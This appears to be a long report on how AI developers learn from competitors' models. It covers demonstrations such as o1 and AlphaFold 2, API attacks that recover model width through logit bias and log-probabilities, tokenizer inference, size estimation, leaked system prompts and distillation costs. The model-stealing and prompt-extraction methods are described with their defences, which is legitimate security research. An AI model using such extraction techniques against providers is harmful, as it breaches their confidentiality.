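OpenAI's charts had given followers something to check besides the final score. If their accuracy kept rising with more RL and longer reasoning, they were probably on the right track. DeepSeek (2024) launched R1-Lite-Preview with its own chart, in which the AIME score rose as the model thought for longer. The preview came without a model card or details of its training, according to Maginative's *Chinese AI lab DeepSeek challenges OpenAI with new reasoning model*. An observer in *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release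 weights* thought it was stronger than o1-preview at mathematics but weaker outside mathematics and coding, and had previously believed that Chinese companies were at least a year behind.

Followers could move this fast partly because RL starts from an existing base model, so they didn't have to repeat pretraining. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic had reasoning models working within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Even if the rumour is true, Anthropic was more than two weeks behind, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

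Although others quickly followed o1, its demonstration left parts of the method unclear. Soon after the release, Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1* guessed that o1 generated several candidates for each reasoning step in parallel and used a reward model to score each step. It also guessed that OpenAI had paid skilled people to write example reasoning. *o1 a technical primer* describes a simpler method, in which RL teaches the model to search within its own reasoning trace, without a separate search program. Outsiders could not tell from the announcement which was right.

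DeepSeek then showed that the simpler method worked, at least for its own models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, which the company trained by RL with the simple grading rules described earlier and no example reasoning to imitate first. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% over thousands of training steps, close to the score OpenAI had published for o1. DeepSeek had also tried step scoring and tree search, which were close to the experts' best guesses about o1, but neither worked for it. Step scoring failed because reasoning steps were hard to define and judge, and a model used as the judge could be fooled. A follower who had copied the experts' guesses might have spent months on these approaches.

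OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek also trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If this is true, the demonstration was only part of what DeepSeek got from OpenAI.

### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

AlphaFold 2, the predecessor of the AlphaFold 3 model discussed above, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. On 30 November 2020, the organisers of the CASP14 competition announced that AlphaFold 2 had won by a wide margin. Entrants in CASP predict structures that experimenters have worked out but not yet published, so other scientists had little reason to doubt the result. DeepMind outlined the design at the competition's conference but did not publish its paper until 15 July 2021. The same day, a group led by Minkyung Baek and David Baker at the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, which it had posted as a preprint a month earlier.

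According to Epoch AI, the group knew some of AlphaFold 2's main features in advance. DeepMind had trained the system as a whole, from sets of related protein sequences to the finished structure. The system used attention, and the part that built the structure treated a rotated protein as the same protein. The group did not know the specific architecture, loss functions or training techniques.

RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2 but did not match it. Its predicted structures for the CASP14 proteins scored an average of 80.3% for similarity to the real ones, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, according to figures Epoch AI read off a chart. Some of that gap presumably reflects details DeepMind had not yet published. A difference in computation could also explain part of it, but it isn't clear which model used more. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much as AlphaFold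 2, which implies a peak speed of about 30 trillion operations a second for each of its V100 chips. At the chips' full 125 trillion, RoseTTAFold would have used about twice as much as AlphaFold 2.

There is good evidence that DeepMind's demonstration influenced this group. Baek, Baker and their colleagues wrote in their paper that DeepMind's results had intrigued them and that they had tried different combinations of the features described at the conference. But Baker's laboratory was unusually experienced, having come second at CASP14 and worked on predicting protein structures for more than twenty years. A less experienced group would probably have gained less from the same hints.

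### Open versions of Deep Research

On 2 February 2025, OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that spends up to half an hour searching the web and then writes a report with sources. Hugging Face published an open version two days later, after its staff had given themselves 24 hours to reproduce the product. OpenAI had reported a score of 67.4% on GAIA, a set of questions that require several steps of searching, reading and calculating. Hugging Face's version scored 55.2%, or 91 of 165 questions. The best earlier open system, Microsoft's Magentic-One, had scored about 46%.

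Only the software around the model was open, and Hugging Face got its best score by running o1 through OpenAI's API. Its engineers let the model write each action as a short program, and the score fell to 33% when they switched to a more common format. OpenAI had used RL to train a version of o3, its next reasoning model, to browse the web. Hugging Face could not reproduce that in a day, and the remaining 12-point gap may come from the stronger model, the extra training or both. In September 2025, Alibaba released Tongyi DeepResearch, an open-weight model trained for this kind of work. It scored 43.4% on BrowseComp, a harder set of web-search questions, compared with 51.5% for OpenAI's product.

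Google launched a product called Deep Research in December 2024, before OpenAI released one with the same name and purpose. Hugging Face nevertheless set out to reproduce OpenAI's version, whose scores had been widely publicised. The first demonstration of a capability may not impress people enough to make them act on it.

### Followers who were already on the way

If several teams are working on the same problem, one will finish first, and the others' releases will look like copies. Judging how much a demonstration mattered requires knowing what the other teams would have done without it.

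DeepSeek had been working on related methods well before o1. In December 2023, its researchers helped write a paper on scoring each step of a mathematical solution automatically. In February 2024, DeepSeek published GRPO, the RL algorithm it later used for R1. GRPO has the model attempt the same question several times and compares each attempt's reward, r, with the average for the group:

advantage = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

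Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the right ones more likely. GRPO saves a lot of memory and computation because it doesn't need the second model, usually about as large as the first, that older algorithms used to estimate how well an attempt was going. Alibaba used GRPO in August 2024 to train its Qwen2-Math models, a month before OpenAI announced o1.

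Both companies therefore already had a suitable RL algorithm, but neither had a model like o1. *DeepSeek-R1* credits o1 with being the first to improve results by lengthening the reasoning trace. It adds that no earlier method had matched o1's general reasoning, and that DeepSeek's own earlier work had relied heavily on supervised data. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek dropped that data and applied RL to a much stronger base model. OpenAI's charts were a good reason to try RL on a large scale, and so was the new base model, because RL can only reinforce good attempts if the model sometimes makes them.

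*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces the path from GRPO to R1, notes that DeepSeek gives no dates for its failed attempts at step scoring and tree search beyond placing them in the early stages of the project. Exact dates might show whether o1 influenced the project. If DeepSeek abandoned both approaches before o1 came out in September 2024, it was already close to its final method. If it abandoned them later, o1 may have changed its direction.

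Hints of o1's capabilities were public before OpenAI announced the model. Interconnects recounts that news of an OpenAI project called Q* leaked in November 2023, with the claim that the model could solve certain mathematical problems given vast computing resources. Anyone who took the leak seriously had a ten-month head start on those who waited for the announcement.

The case studies described earlier include a rough estimate that GPT-3 arrived about 11 months sooner than the field would have expected, with a range of 5 to 17 months, based on trends in computation and one researcher's recollection. A similar estimate for o1 would involve guessing when Google, Anthropic or DeepSeek would have shown a reasoning model if OpenAI had not. DeepSeek's earlier papers suggest that it would have developed one without OpenAI, so o1 probably brought R1 forward by months rather than years.

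### A test with AI models as the researchers

We can't observe how AI research would have gone without o1, but researchers can give an AI model a problem that someone has already solved and control what the model knows about the solution. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by Epoch AI. Epoch AI chose a training technique too recent to be in the training data of two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

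The technique comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In ordinary RL on programming tasks, the model learns little more from a failed attempt than that it failed. With this technique, the training program shows the model its failed attempt and the feedback, such as an error message, then recalculates the probability the model assigns to each token it wrote. A token whose probability drops sharply was probably part of the mistake, so the model gets guidance on each token instead of one grade for the whole attempt.

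GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and had to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. Neither came close to the human result. Owen and Bye credit GPT-5.6 Sol with 15% of the human technique's gain after allowing for its slower training, or 35% without that allowance and on a generous reading. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical runs and benefited from lucky results, which Epoch AI's researchers had to find and exclude.

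Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper during training. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the technique, though it still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but stopped after several poor results. Owen and Bye think Astra's memory of the paper explains most of its score, but Astra is also newer than GPT-5.6 Sol and may be better at research. Comparing one model with and without the paper avoids that problem. In a separate experiment, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the paper's text, and the model still did not match the original result. Carrying out a published idea evidently takes considerable skill, for AI models as it did for the engineers who tried to copy GPT-3.

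The test provides less evidence about proof-of-concept releases, because it varied the models' knowledge of the method. To measure the effect of a demonstration, the researchers would have to tell half the models that someone had already achieved a certain gain, without telling them how, and see whether those models searched longer or found more. This would be easy to add to the experiment, though an AI model told to keep trying may not respond to encouraging news the way a company's managers do.

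### Announcing a model without releasing it

A developer can demonstrate a capability without letting the public use it. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations but published its results. Import AI (2026) reports a score of 93.9% for the model on SWE-Bench, a set of real software faults to repair. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to trusted partners at first, on 26 June 2026, but publicised its score of 88.8 on a test of command-line work (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*).

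AlphaFold 2 is the best evidence that an announcement can be enough for competitors to build a similar model. Baker's group could not run AlphaFold 2 while building RoseTTAFold, and had only the competition results and DeepMind's outline. But CASP's independent blind test had confirmed those results. Competitors have more reason to doubt scores that a company reports for its own model, at least until organisations with access confirm them.

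GPT-3 is evidence that public access matters too. Excitement about it took off when people began posting what they had made with the API, not when OpenAI published the paper. Researchers who read the paper could see how much the model had improved, but the executives and investors who decide how much to spend on the next model may have needed to see GPT-3 write something.

A high score on an old benchmark also gives followers a poor target. Import AI considers SWE-Bench effectively saturated at 93.9%, since the remaining failures may partly reflect errors in the benchmark. A follower can learn from this score that very good automatic bug repair is possible, but not which harder tasks the model can do. Customers of a released model find that out within days, and a follower can build its own tests around what they report.

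Restricting access to a model does much more to stop competitors from training on its outputs than to stop them from learning what it can do. Epoch AI lists restricted access among the main limits on distillation, because a company cannot easily collect answers from a model it isn't allowed to use. The restriction also has to come early. By the time GPT-5.6 Sol launched, Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 from the public under a US export-control directive, but competitors had already seen what Fable 5 could do.

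It is still unclear how much restriction slows followers overall. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model in October 2026 scored about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models from six or seven months earlier. That gap alone doesn't show whether the open-weight model's developer learned more from announcements, from models it could use or from its own research.

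## What API outputs reveal about a model's design

An API exposes information besides the model's answers, such as token probabilities and response times. Researchers have used this information to work out the exact width of several closed models and to roughly estimate the total size of others.

### Why the scores give away the width

After its last layer, a model has a list of numbers, h, whose length is the model's width. It turns h into logits by multiplying it by a table of weights, W:

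z = W h

W has a row for every token in the vocabulary and a column for every number in h. The result, z, is a list with one logit per token. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, so each prompt produces about 100,000 logits, but the model computes them from h, which is a much shorter list.

Suppose a model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens. Three prompts might give these logits:

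| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, h = (3, 1) | Prompt 2, h = (1, 2) | Prompt 3, h = (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| D | (2, −1) | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| E | (−1, 1) | −2 | 1 | −5 |

An outsider who sees only the logits can still notice that the third set equals twice the first minus the second in every entry. Any further prompt would also give some combination of the first two sets. Five logits could vary in five independent ways, but these vary in only two, so the model's width is 2. In general, a collection of logit lists can't span more dimensions than the model's width, so the number of dimensions stops growing once an outsider has collected enough lists.

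In a real model, rounding errors blur the pattern slightly, so researchers measure how much the logits vary in each independent direction and look for the point where the variation drops almost to zero. APIs usually return log-probabilities instead of logits. For a given prompt, these are the logits with the same amount subtracted from each, which is easy to correct for.

### Two attacks in 2024

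In March 2024, two teams showed that this worked on commercial models. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) first tested the method on six open models and estimated the width of five of them to within one dimension. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768, because that model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

OpenAI then let them try it on five of its closed models. Its API showed log-probabilities for only the top five tokens, but its logit bias option let customers add a number to a token's logit to encourage or ban that token. Together, these features exposed every logit, because a customer could push any token into the top five, read its log-probability and correct for the added number.

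Carlini and colleagues found widths of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, for $1 or $2 each. They also found the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for $200 and $800, but did not publish them at OpenAI's request. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right.

Carlini and colleagues also recovered the table W itself for ada ($4) and babbage ($12), but not exactly, because an outsider never sees h and many versions of W fit the logits equally well. In the toy model, doubling the first column of W and halving the first number in every h would leave all the logits unchanged. The table is also a small part of the model. With GPT-3's width and vocabulary, it would hold only about a third of 1% of the weights. The researchers saw no obvious way to reach the layers below, because those layers don't just multiply and add.

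In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently applied the same idea to gpt-3.5-turbo for less than $1,000. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of probabilities and found that the variation dropped off between 4,600 and 4,650 dimensions. They took the true width to be 4,096, because widths are traditionally powers of two and about 500 corrupted outputs would explain the difference. This argument is weak because neither GPT-3's width of 12,288 nor babbage-002's 1,536 is a power of two. A width of 4,608, which Google used for one of its Gemma 2 models, would also fit the measurement, without any corrupted outputs.

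Carlini's team warned the providers before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. As one defence, the team suggested stopping customers from using logit bias and log-probabilities in the same request, since having both made the attack about ten times cheaper. Hiding the log-probabilities altogether would not be enough, because a patient customer could still find out how large a bias each token needs to become the model's top choice. Finlayson and colleagues thought that removing logit bias would work, but customers also use it for legitimate purposes, such as blocking unwanted words.

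### What APIs return in 2026

Sources differ on how far providers have restricted these outputs since. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now return a log-probability only for the token the model chose, and no longer offer logit bias. But OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion*, which lists models as recent as GPT-6 Astra, still documents both logit bias and log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each position. It notes that support differs between models, particularly the newer reasoning models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message saying that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities. Another developer reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that both models returned them with reasoning switched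 off.

Google's main Gemini API does not return log-probabilities, but its Vertex AI service does, according to *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026). In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested the models on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, and got log-probabilities from 23% of the endpoints they could reach. Those included every available xAI model, but many of the others were open-weight models, whose design is already public.

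Ellis and colleagues also tested what an outsider can still learn from the most restrictive kind of API. Their method, NightVision, repeats a set of unusual prompts until the same tokens have appeared in response to all of them. This slowly fills in a table of scores like the one above. The method estimates depth from response times, because a long prompt takes longer to process in a model with more layers. Across 32 open models, the average error in width was 23%, and the estimated width was exactly right for 4 of them. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53% on average.

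The method is also expensive. It typically needed about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million tokens. That was 12 to 190 times the cost of the 2024 attack. Ellis and colleagues ran the test models themselves, and none was wider than 4,096. A commercial provider's response times also depend on its hardware and on how busy it is, so the errors for a large closed model would probably be bigger.

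Recovering more of the last layer quickly becomes impractical as models get larger. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, examined a way to remove much of the remaining uncertainty about W. The cost of the API calls grows slightly faster than the cube of the model's width, so doubling the width raises it more than eightfold. They estimated this cost at about $1,000 for babbage-002, more than $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and more than $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the calculation after the API calls would take thousands of years with their software.

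### What a tokenizer reveals about training data

Many developers publish their tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. To build the usual kind, developers split a sample of text into single characters, merge the most common adjacent pair into a new token, and repeat this tens of thousands of times. The tokenizer stores the merges in order, so the list shows which pairs were most common in the sample.

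Suppose that "th" appears 30 times per thousand characters in English prose and 5 times in program code, while "):" appears 20 times in code and never in prose. If c is the share of code in the sample and the tokenizer merged "):" first, then

20c > 5c + 30(1 − c),

which means that more than two-thirds of the sample was code. Thousands of comparisons like this, across many languages and kinds of text, narrow the range from both sides.

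*Data Mixture Inference* (2024) introduced this method, which recovered the proportions with high precision for tokenizers whose training text was known. It put the non-English share at 39% for GPT-4o's tokenizer, much higher than for its predecessors, and the share of code at about 60% for the tokenizers of GPT-3.5 and Claude. These figures describe the tokenizer's training text, and a developer can train the model itself on a different mixture. A follower could reasonably conclude that OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to handle more languages, but not that 39% of the model's training data was non-English.

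### Estimating size from price, speed and knowledge

Larger models generally cost more to run and respond more slowly, so price and speed give some idea of size. To generate a token, the chips have to read all the weights the model uses for that token. Suppose a server can read 20 trillion bytes a second and a customer receives 100 tokens a second. The server can read at most 200 billion bytes per token, so the model uses at most 200 billion weights per token if each weight takes one byte, or 100 billion if each takes two.

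An outsider usually knows neither the server's speed nor the number of bytes per weight. Some providers also have a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check in a single pass, which invalidates the calculation. Prices depend on the provider's profit margin and on how many customers share the chips. Li (2026) reports in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that estimates of this kind, such as Epoch AI's, can be wrong by a factor of two or more.

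Li tried to estimate a model's size from the facts it has stored. A model can't use reasoning to work out the year an obscure museum opened, so it has to store the fact in its weights, and a larger model has room for more such facts. Li wrote 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity and tested 93 open-weight models of known size. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. To check the method, Li predicted each model's size using the other 92, and 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the true size. The 90% range for a single model extends a factor of 3.2 above and below the estimate, which for GPT-5.5 means 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters.

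Refusals can badly distort the estimates. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 was 236 billion parameters, less than a fifth of the estimate for Opus 4.6. Li thinks this is because the newer model refuses to answer more often, not because it is smaller.

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's size from how often it can supply the next word in well-known texts such as *Hamlet* and the Bible. For 19 open-weight models that use all their weights for every token, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size. For mixture-of-experts models, the method gives only a minimum size, which in 16 tests was between 11% and 86% of the true size.

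Some closed models appear in both studies:

| Model | Nikolić's minimum | Li's estimate (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion | 1.6 trillion (503 billion–5.1 trillion) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 billion | 766 billion (240 billion–2.5 trillion) |
| GPT-4.1 | 111 billion | 2.2 trillion (677 billion–6.9 trillion) |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion | 1.1 trillion (334 billion–3.4 trillion) |

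The two sets of figures put the models in a different order. Li's estimate for GPT-4.1 is almost three times his estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Nikolić's minimum for GPT-4.1 is little more than a quarter of the minimum for Sonnet. The figures don't strictly contradict each other, because a model can be much larger than its minimum, but at least one of the methods must be affected by something besides size, such as differences in training data or in how readily the models answer.

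### Exposed system prompts

A system prompt is text that a provider adds before the user's first message, with instructions about tone, tools and subjects to avoid. Users have often gotten chatbots to repeat their system prompts. But a model can make up a plausible prompt, so a leak is more convincing when several people get the same wording in separate conversations. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps.

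Log-probabilities can reveal hidden prompts too, because they depend on all the text the model has processed so far, and researchers have trained models to reconstruct that text from them. Log-probabilities also show when a provider has changed something. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent a single letter to an API and compared the log-probabilities of the first token returned. In tests on small open models, this method often detected a single step of further training. Checking one model every hour would cost about 14 cents a year, but the method doesn't show whether the provider changed the prompt, the weights or just the hardware.

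A system prompt can have a large effect on how a chatbot behaves. In 2025, xAI's Grok ran with altered prompts on the social network X three times, and xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. Another developer can copy a leaked prompt in minutes, including its tool descriptions and instructions for using them. But the prompt only directs abilities the model already has, so copying it won't make a weaker model as capable as the original.

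### What a follower gains

Width alone is a poor guide to a model's size. By the formula used earlier for GPT-3, a model with a width of 4,096 has about 6.4 billion parameters if it has 32 layers and 12.9 billion if it has 64. A mixture-of-experts model of the same width could have many times more. Knowing the width must also save a follower little, since Cottier estimates that even knowing every hyperparameter would save little.

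A reliable figure for total size would be more useful, because it would let a follower estimate how many chips it needs to train and run a similar model. But the top of each of Li's 90% ranges is about ten times the bottom, which is too wide for planning a budget. A follower that had already guessed the size from other evidence might still find the ranges reassuring.

None of these methods recovers the full weights, and apart from the hints in the tokenizer, they reveal almost nothing about how a model was trained. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer they extracted, and left open whether attacks like theirs add much to the threat from distillation. Distillation looks like a better use of a follower's money. NightVision might need $400,000 to roughly estimate one model's dimensions. At $10 per million output tokens, the same amount would buy 40 billion tokens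 of the model's answers to train on.

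## Training a model on another model's outputs

Distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, began as a way for companies to shrink their own models. A company that owns the teacher can train the student on every probability the teacher computes. A competitor usually gets only the teacher's text and has to use a cruder method, but the student can still learn a lot if that text includes the teacher's reasoning.

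### Matching the teacher's probabilities

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted to replace a large network, or a group of networks, with a small one that takes less computation to run. They trained the small network on the probabilities that the large one gave to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. For a picture of a BMW, a good image classifier gives "garbage truck" a very low probability and "carrot" a far lower one. The small network can learn from these probabilities that BMWs look more like garbage trucks than like carrots, which it couldn't learn from the label "BMW" alone.

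The training program minimises the loss

L = −Σ qₖ ln(pₖ)

where qₖ is the teacher's probability for option k, pₖ is the student's, and the sum runs over all the options. In a language model the options are the tokens in the vocabulary, and the program adds up the loss over every position in the text. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. If the teacher were certain of one token, the formula would shrink to −ln(p), the ordinary training loss.

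A teacher that is almost certain causes a problem, because the probabilities of the wrong answers are then too small to affect the loss. Hinton and his co-authors therefore divided the logits by a number T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities:

qₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the teacher's logits are 10 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and −2 for carrot. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 99.75%, 0.25% and 0.0006%. At a temperature of 4, they are 78.6%, 17.5% and 3.9%, which are large enough for the student to learn from all three. The student uses the same temperature during training and 1 afterwards.

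Hinton and colleagues trained a large network and a smaller one to recognise handwritten digits. In testing, the large network made 67 errors and the smaller one made 146. When the smaller network (the student) was also trained to match the probabilities produced by the large one (the teacher), it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected its tendency to answer "3" too rarely, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. That figure is optimistic, because they chose the correction that gave the best test result. But the student had seen no 3s in training, and could only have learned about them from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

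### Learning from text alone

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, applied the idea to translation. Ideally, the student would match the teacher's probability for every possible sentence, but there are far too many sentences to add up. They had the teacher translate each sentence in the training set and trained the student to reproduce the translation:

L = −Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

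Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student assigns to that token given the prompt and the earlier tokens. This is the loss that developers use for SFT, except that the answers come from the teacher. Their best student ran ten times faster than the teacher and translated almost as well.

The student loses information this way. In the German experiments, the translation found by the teacher's search had only 1.3% of the teacher's probability on average, so the student learned nothing directly about the other 98.7%. Developers now usually sample an answer at random from the teacher's probabilities instead of searching for the most likely one. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) proves that training on such samples pushes the student's weights, on average,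 in the same direction as Hinton's loss does at a temperature of 1.

Suppose the teacher continues "The weather today is" with "fine" 60% of the time, "cold" 30% and "wet" 10%. With Hinton's loss, the student learns from all three probabilities at once. With a single sample, training pushes it towards only one word, perhaps "cold". But a thousand samples will include about 600 of "fine", 300 of "cold" and 100 of "wet", so training on all of them moves the student towards the teacher's probabilities. A follower can therefore make up for missing probabilities by paying for more text.

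A follower using an API normally has to train on the teacher's text alone, since most closed models return few log-probabilities or none. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says that Hinton's kind of distillation is impossible through an API. That is a little too strong, because some of OpenAI's models return log-probabilities for the top 20 tokens, which often hold nearly all the probability. But the teacher and student usually cut text into different tokens, so the follower would also have to convert the teacher's probabilities to fit the student's tokens.

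### From prompts to a trained student

A follower starts by choosing prompts. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe their choice in unusual detail in *s1*. They wanted the simplest way to build a reasoning model like o1, and gathered 59,029 questions from 16 sources. More than half came from a collection of online mathematics problems. The rest included old exam papers, science olympiads and brain-teasers from job interviews at trading firms.

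They sent every question to Google's Gemini Flash Thinking and saved its reasoning trace and answer. Google showed the traces at the time but later hid them, which Interconnects attributes to fear of distillation.

Muennighoff and colleagues then dropped questions whose requests had failed, leaving 54,116, and badly formatted ones, leaving 51,581. They also removed every question that either of two Qwen models from Alibaba could already answer, since the student would learn little from it. That left 24,496. They chose the final 1,000 questions, in 50 subjects, by picking a subject at random and then a question within it, favouring questions with long traces.

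A student trained on 1,000 examples chosen at random, or only for length or variety, did around 30% worse on AIME on average than one trained on the 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Training on all 59,000 was hardly better than training on the carefully chosen 1,000.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that, to build its own training set, DeepSeek sampled several answers to each reasoning problem and kept only the correct ones. Where no simple rule could check an answer, DeepSeek had another of its models compare it with a reference solution. It also threw out traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. Muennighoff and colleagues kept wrong answers because they cared more about the reasoning process. Their grader marked only 53.6% of the 1,000 answers as correct.

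SFT on the filtered examples can be quick. The s1 student, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, trained in 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about seven chip-hours.

Many developers then continue with RL, and some alternate between the two stages several times. RL takes more of the follower's own computation, because the student has to learn from its own attempts, which another model's text can't replace. Producing those attempts accounts for most of the computation in RL, according to Interconnects.

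### What the outputs cost

DeepSeek's training set had 804,745 examples with an average length of 5,355 tokens. Mathematics examples averaged about 6,100 tokens and general ones, such as creative writing, about 1,400. In round numbers, a follower that wanted a similar set from an API would need

800,000 examples × 5,000 tokens = 4 billion tokens.

That comes to $40,000 at $10 per million output tokens, the price assumed in the previous section, or $100,000 at $25. A follower that filters the outputs, collecting four answers for each one it keeps, pays four times as much.

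Training on the result is cheaper still. One pass of a 32-billion-parameter student over 4 billion tokens takes

6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations,

about a four-hundredth of the computation for GPT-3. At the speed per chip implied by DeepSeek's V3 report, that is about 630 chip-hours, or less than $1,500 if chips rent for $2 an hour.

These sums leave out pretraining, which is by far the largest expense. The follower avoids it only if it already has a base model or can download one. The sums also apply only if the provider shows the model's reasoning. Most of the tokens in a typical mathematics example are in the reasoning trace, and providers that hide the trace usually still charge for it. A follower using such a provider could spend $40,000 and receive only a small part of the 4 billion tokens.

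Four billion tokens is also modest by current standards. The developers of Olmo 3, a fully open model, used 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning, and according to Interconnects, ten times as many would be very reasonable. At $10 per million tokens, 200 billion would cost $2 million.

### Grading, cleaning and writing tasks

A follower can also benefit from a closed model without training on its answers. Muennighoff and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to grade the Qwen models' attempts and to sort questions by subject. Grading can also supply the rewards for RL on tasks that have no automatic check. DeepSeek used its own V3 model for this. For each pair of answers to a question, it asked V3 four times which was better, varying the order in case position affected the choice. It dropped pairs with close scores and trained a reward model on the remaining 66,000. A follower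 without a good grader could ask a closed model for the same verdicts, which take far fewer tokens than full solutions.

Closed models can write the tasks too. A developer shows the model a few examples and asks for similar ones. Alpaca, an early imitation of ChatGPT, was trained on 52,000 tasks generated this way from 175 human-written ones.

Cleaning data is probably the most common use of another model's outputs. Interconnects describes most distillation as rather benign work of this kind, in which a developer uses many tokens to get a few good ones out of data it already has. Many APIs can do this, so the developer depends less on any single provider, and it can pay as it goes instead of buying chips. Estimates of distillation based only on the text a student model trained on will miss this use entirely.

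### The ChatGPT imitations of 2023

In March 2023, distillation briefly looked like a cheap way to match the best closed models. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) built Alpaca by collecting 52,000 answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 for less than $500 and training a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on them for less than $100. Five of the researchers then compared the two models' answers without knowing which model had written each one. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

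Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, followed a few weeks later. Its developers trained it on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared on a public website, so they didn't need to pay for API outputs. Training cost about $300. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) reported that the model had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. LMSYS based this figure on GPT-4's scores for answers to 80 questions, which totaled 638 for Vicuna and 693 for ChatGPT. It called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was poor at judging mathematics and code.

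Both tests rewarded answers that looked good. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) also checked whether the answers were correct. They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and exam questions, the imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse.

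The imitation models had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the base model also used a list 13% of the time, the imitation model 81%, and ChatGPT on a second attempt 83%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% for the base model to 98% for the imitation model. Crowd workers without specialist knowledge often assumed that a confident, well-organised answer was correct.

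Narrow imitation worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues also had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, and trained LLaMA on those alone:

| Training on ChatGPT outputs | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Questions in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

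ChatGPT scored 31, so the larger student closed 7 points of the 11-point gap. Some of this may be due to format. The test counts an answer only if it matches the reference exactly, so a model that has learned to chat will lose points even when it knows the fact.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining and that a little fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to use that knowledge. If the teacher's answers contain facts the student never learned, the student may learn to guess. They advised open developers to build better base models instead of collecting more imitation data, but acknowledged that they had tried only simple methods and no reinforcement learning.

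### What reasoning traces added

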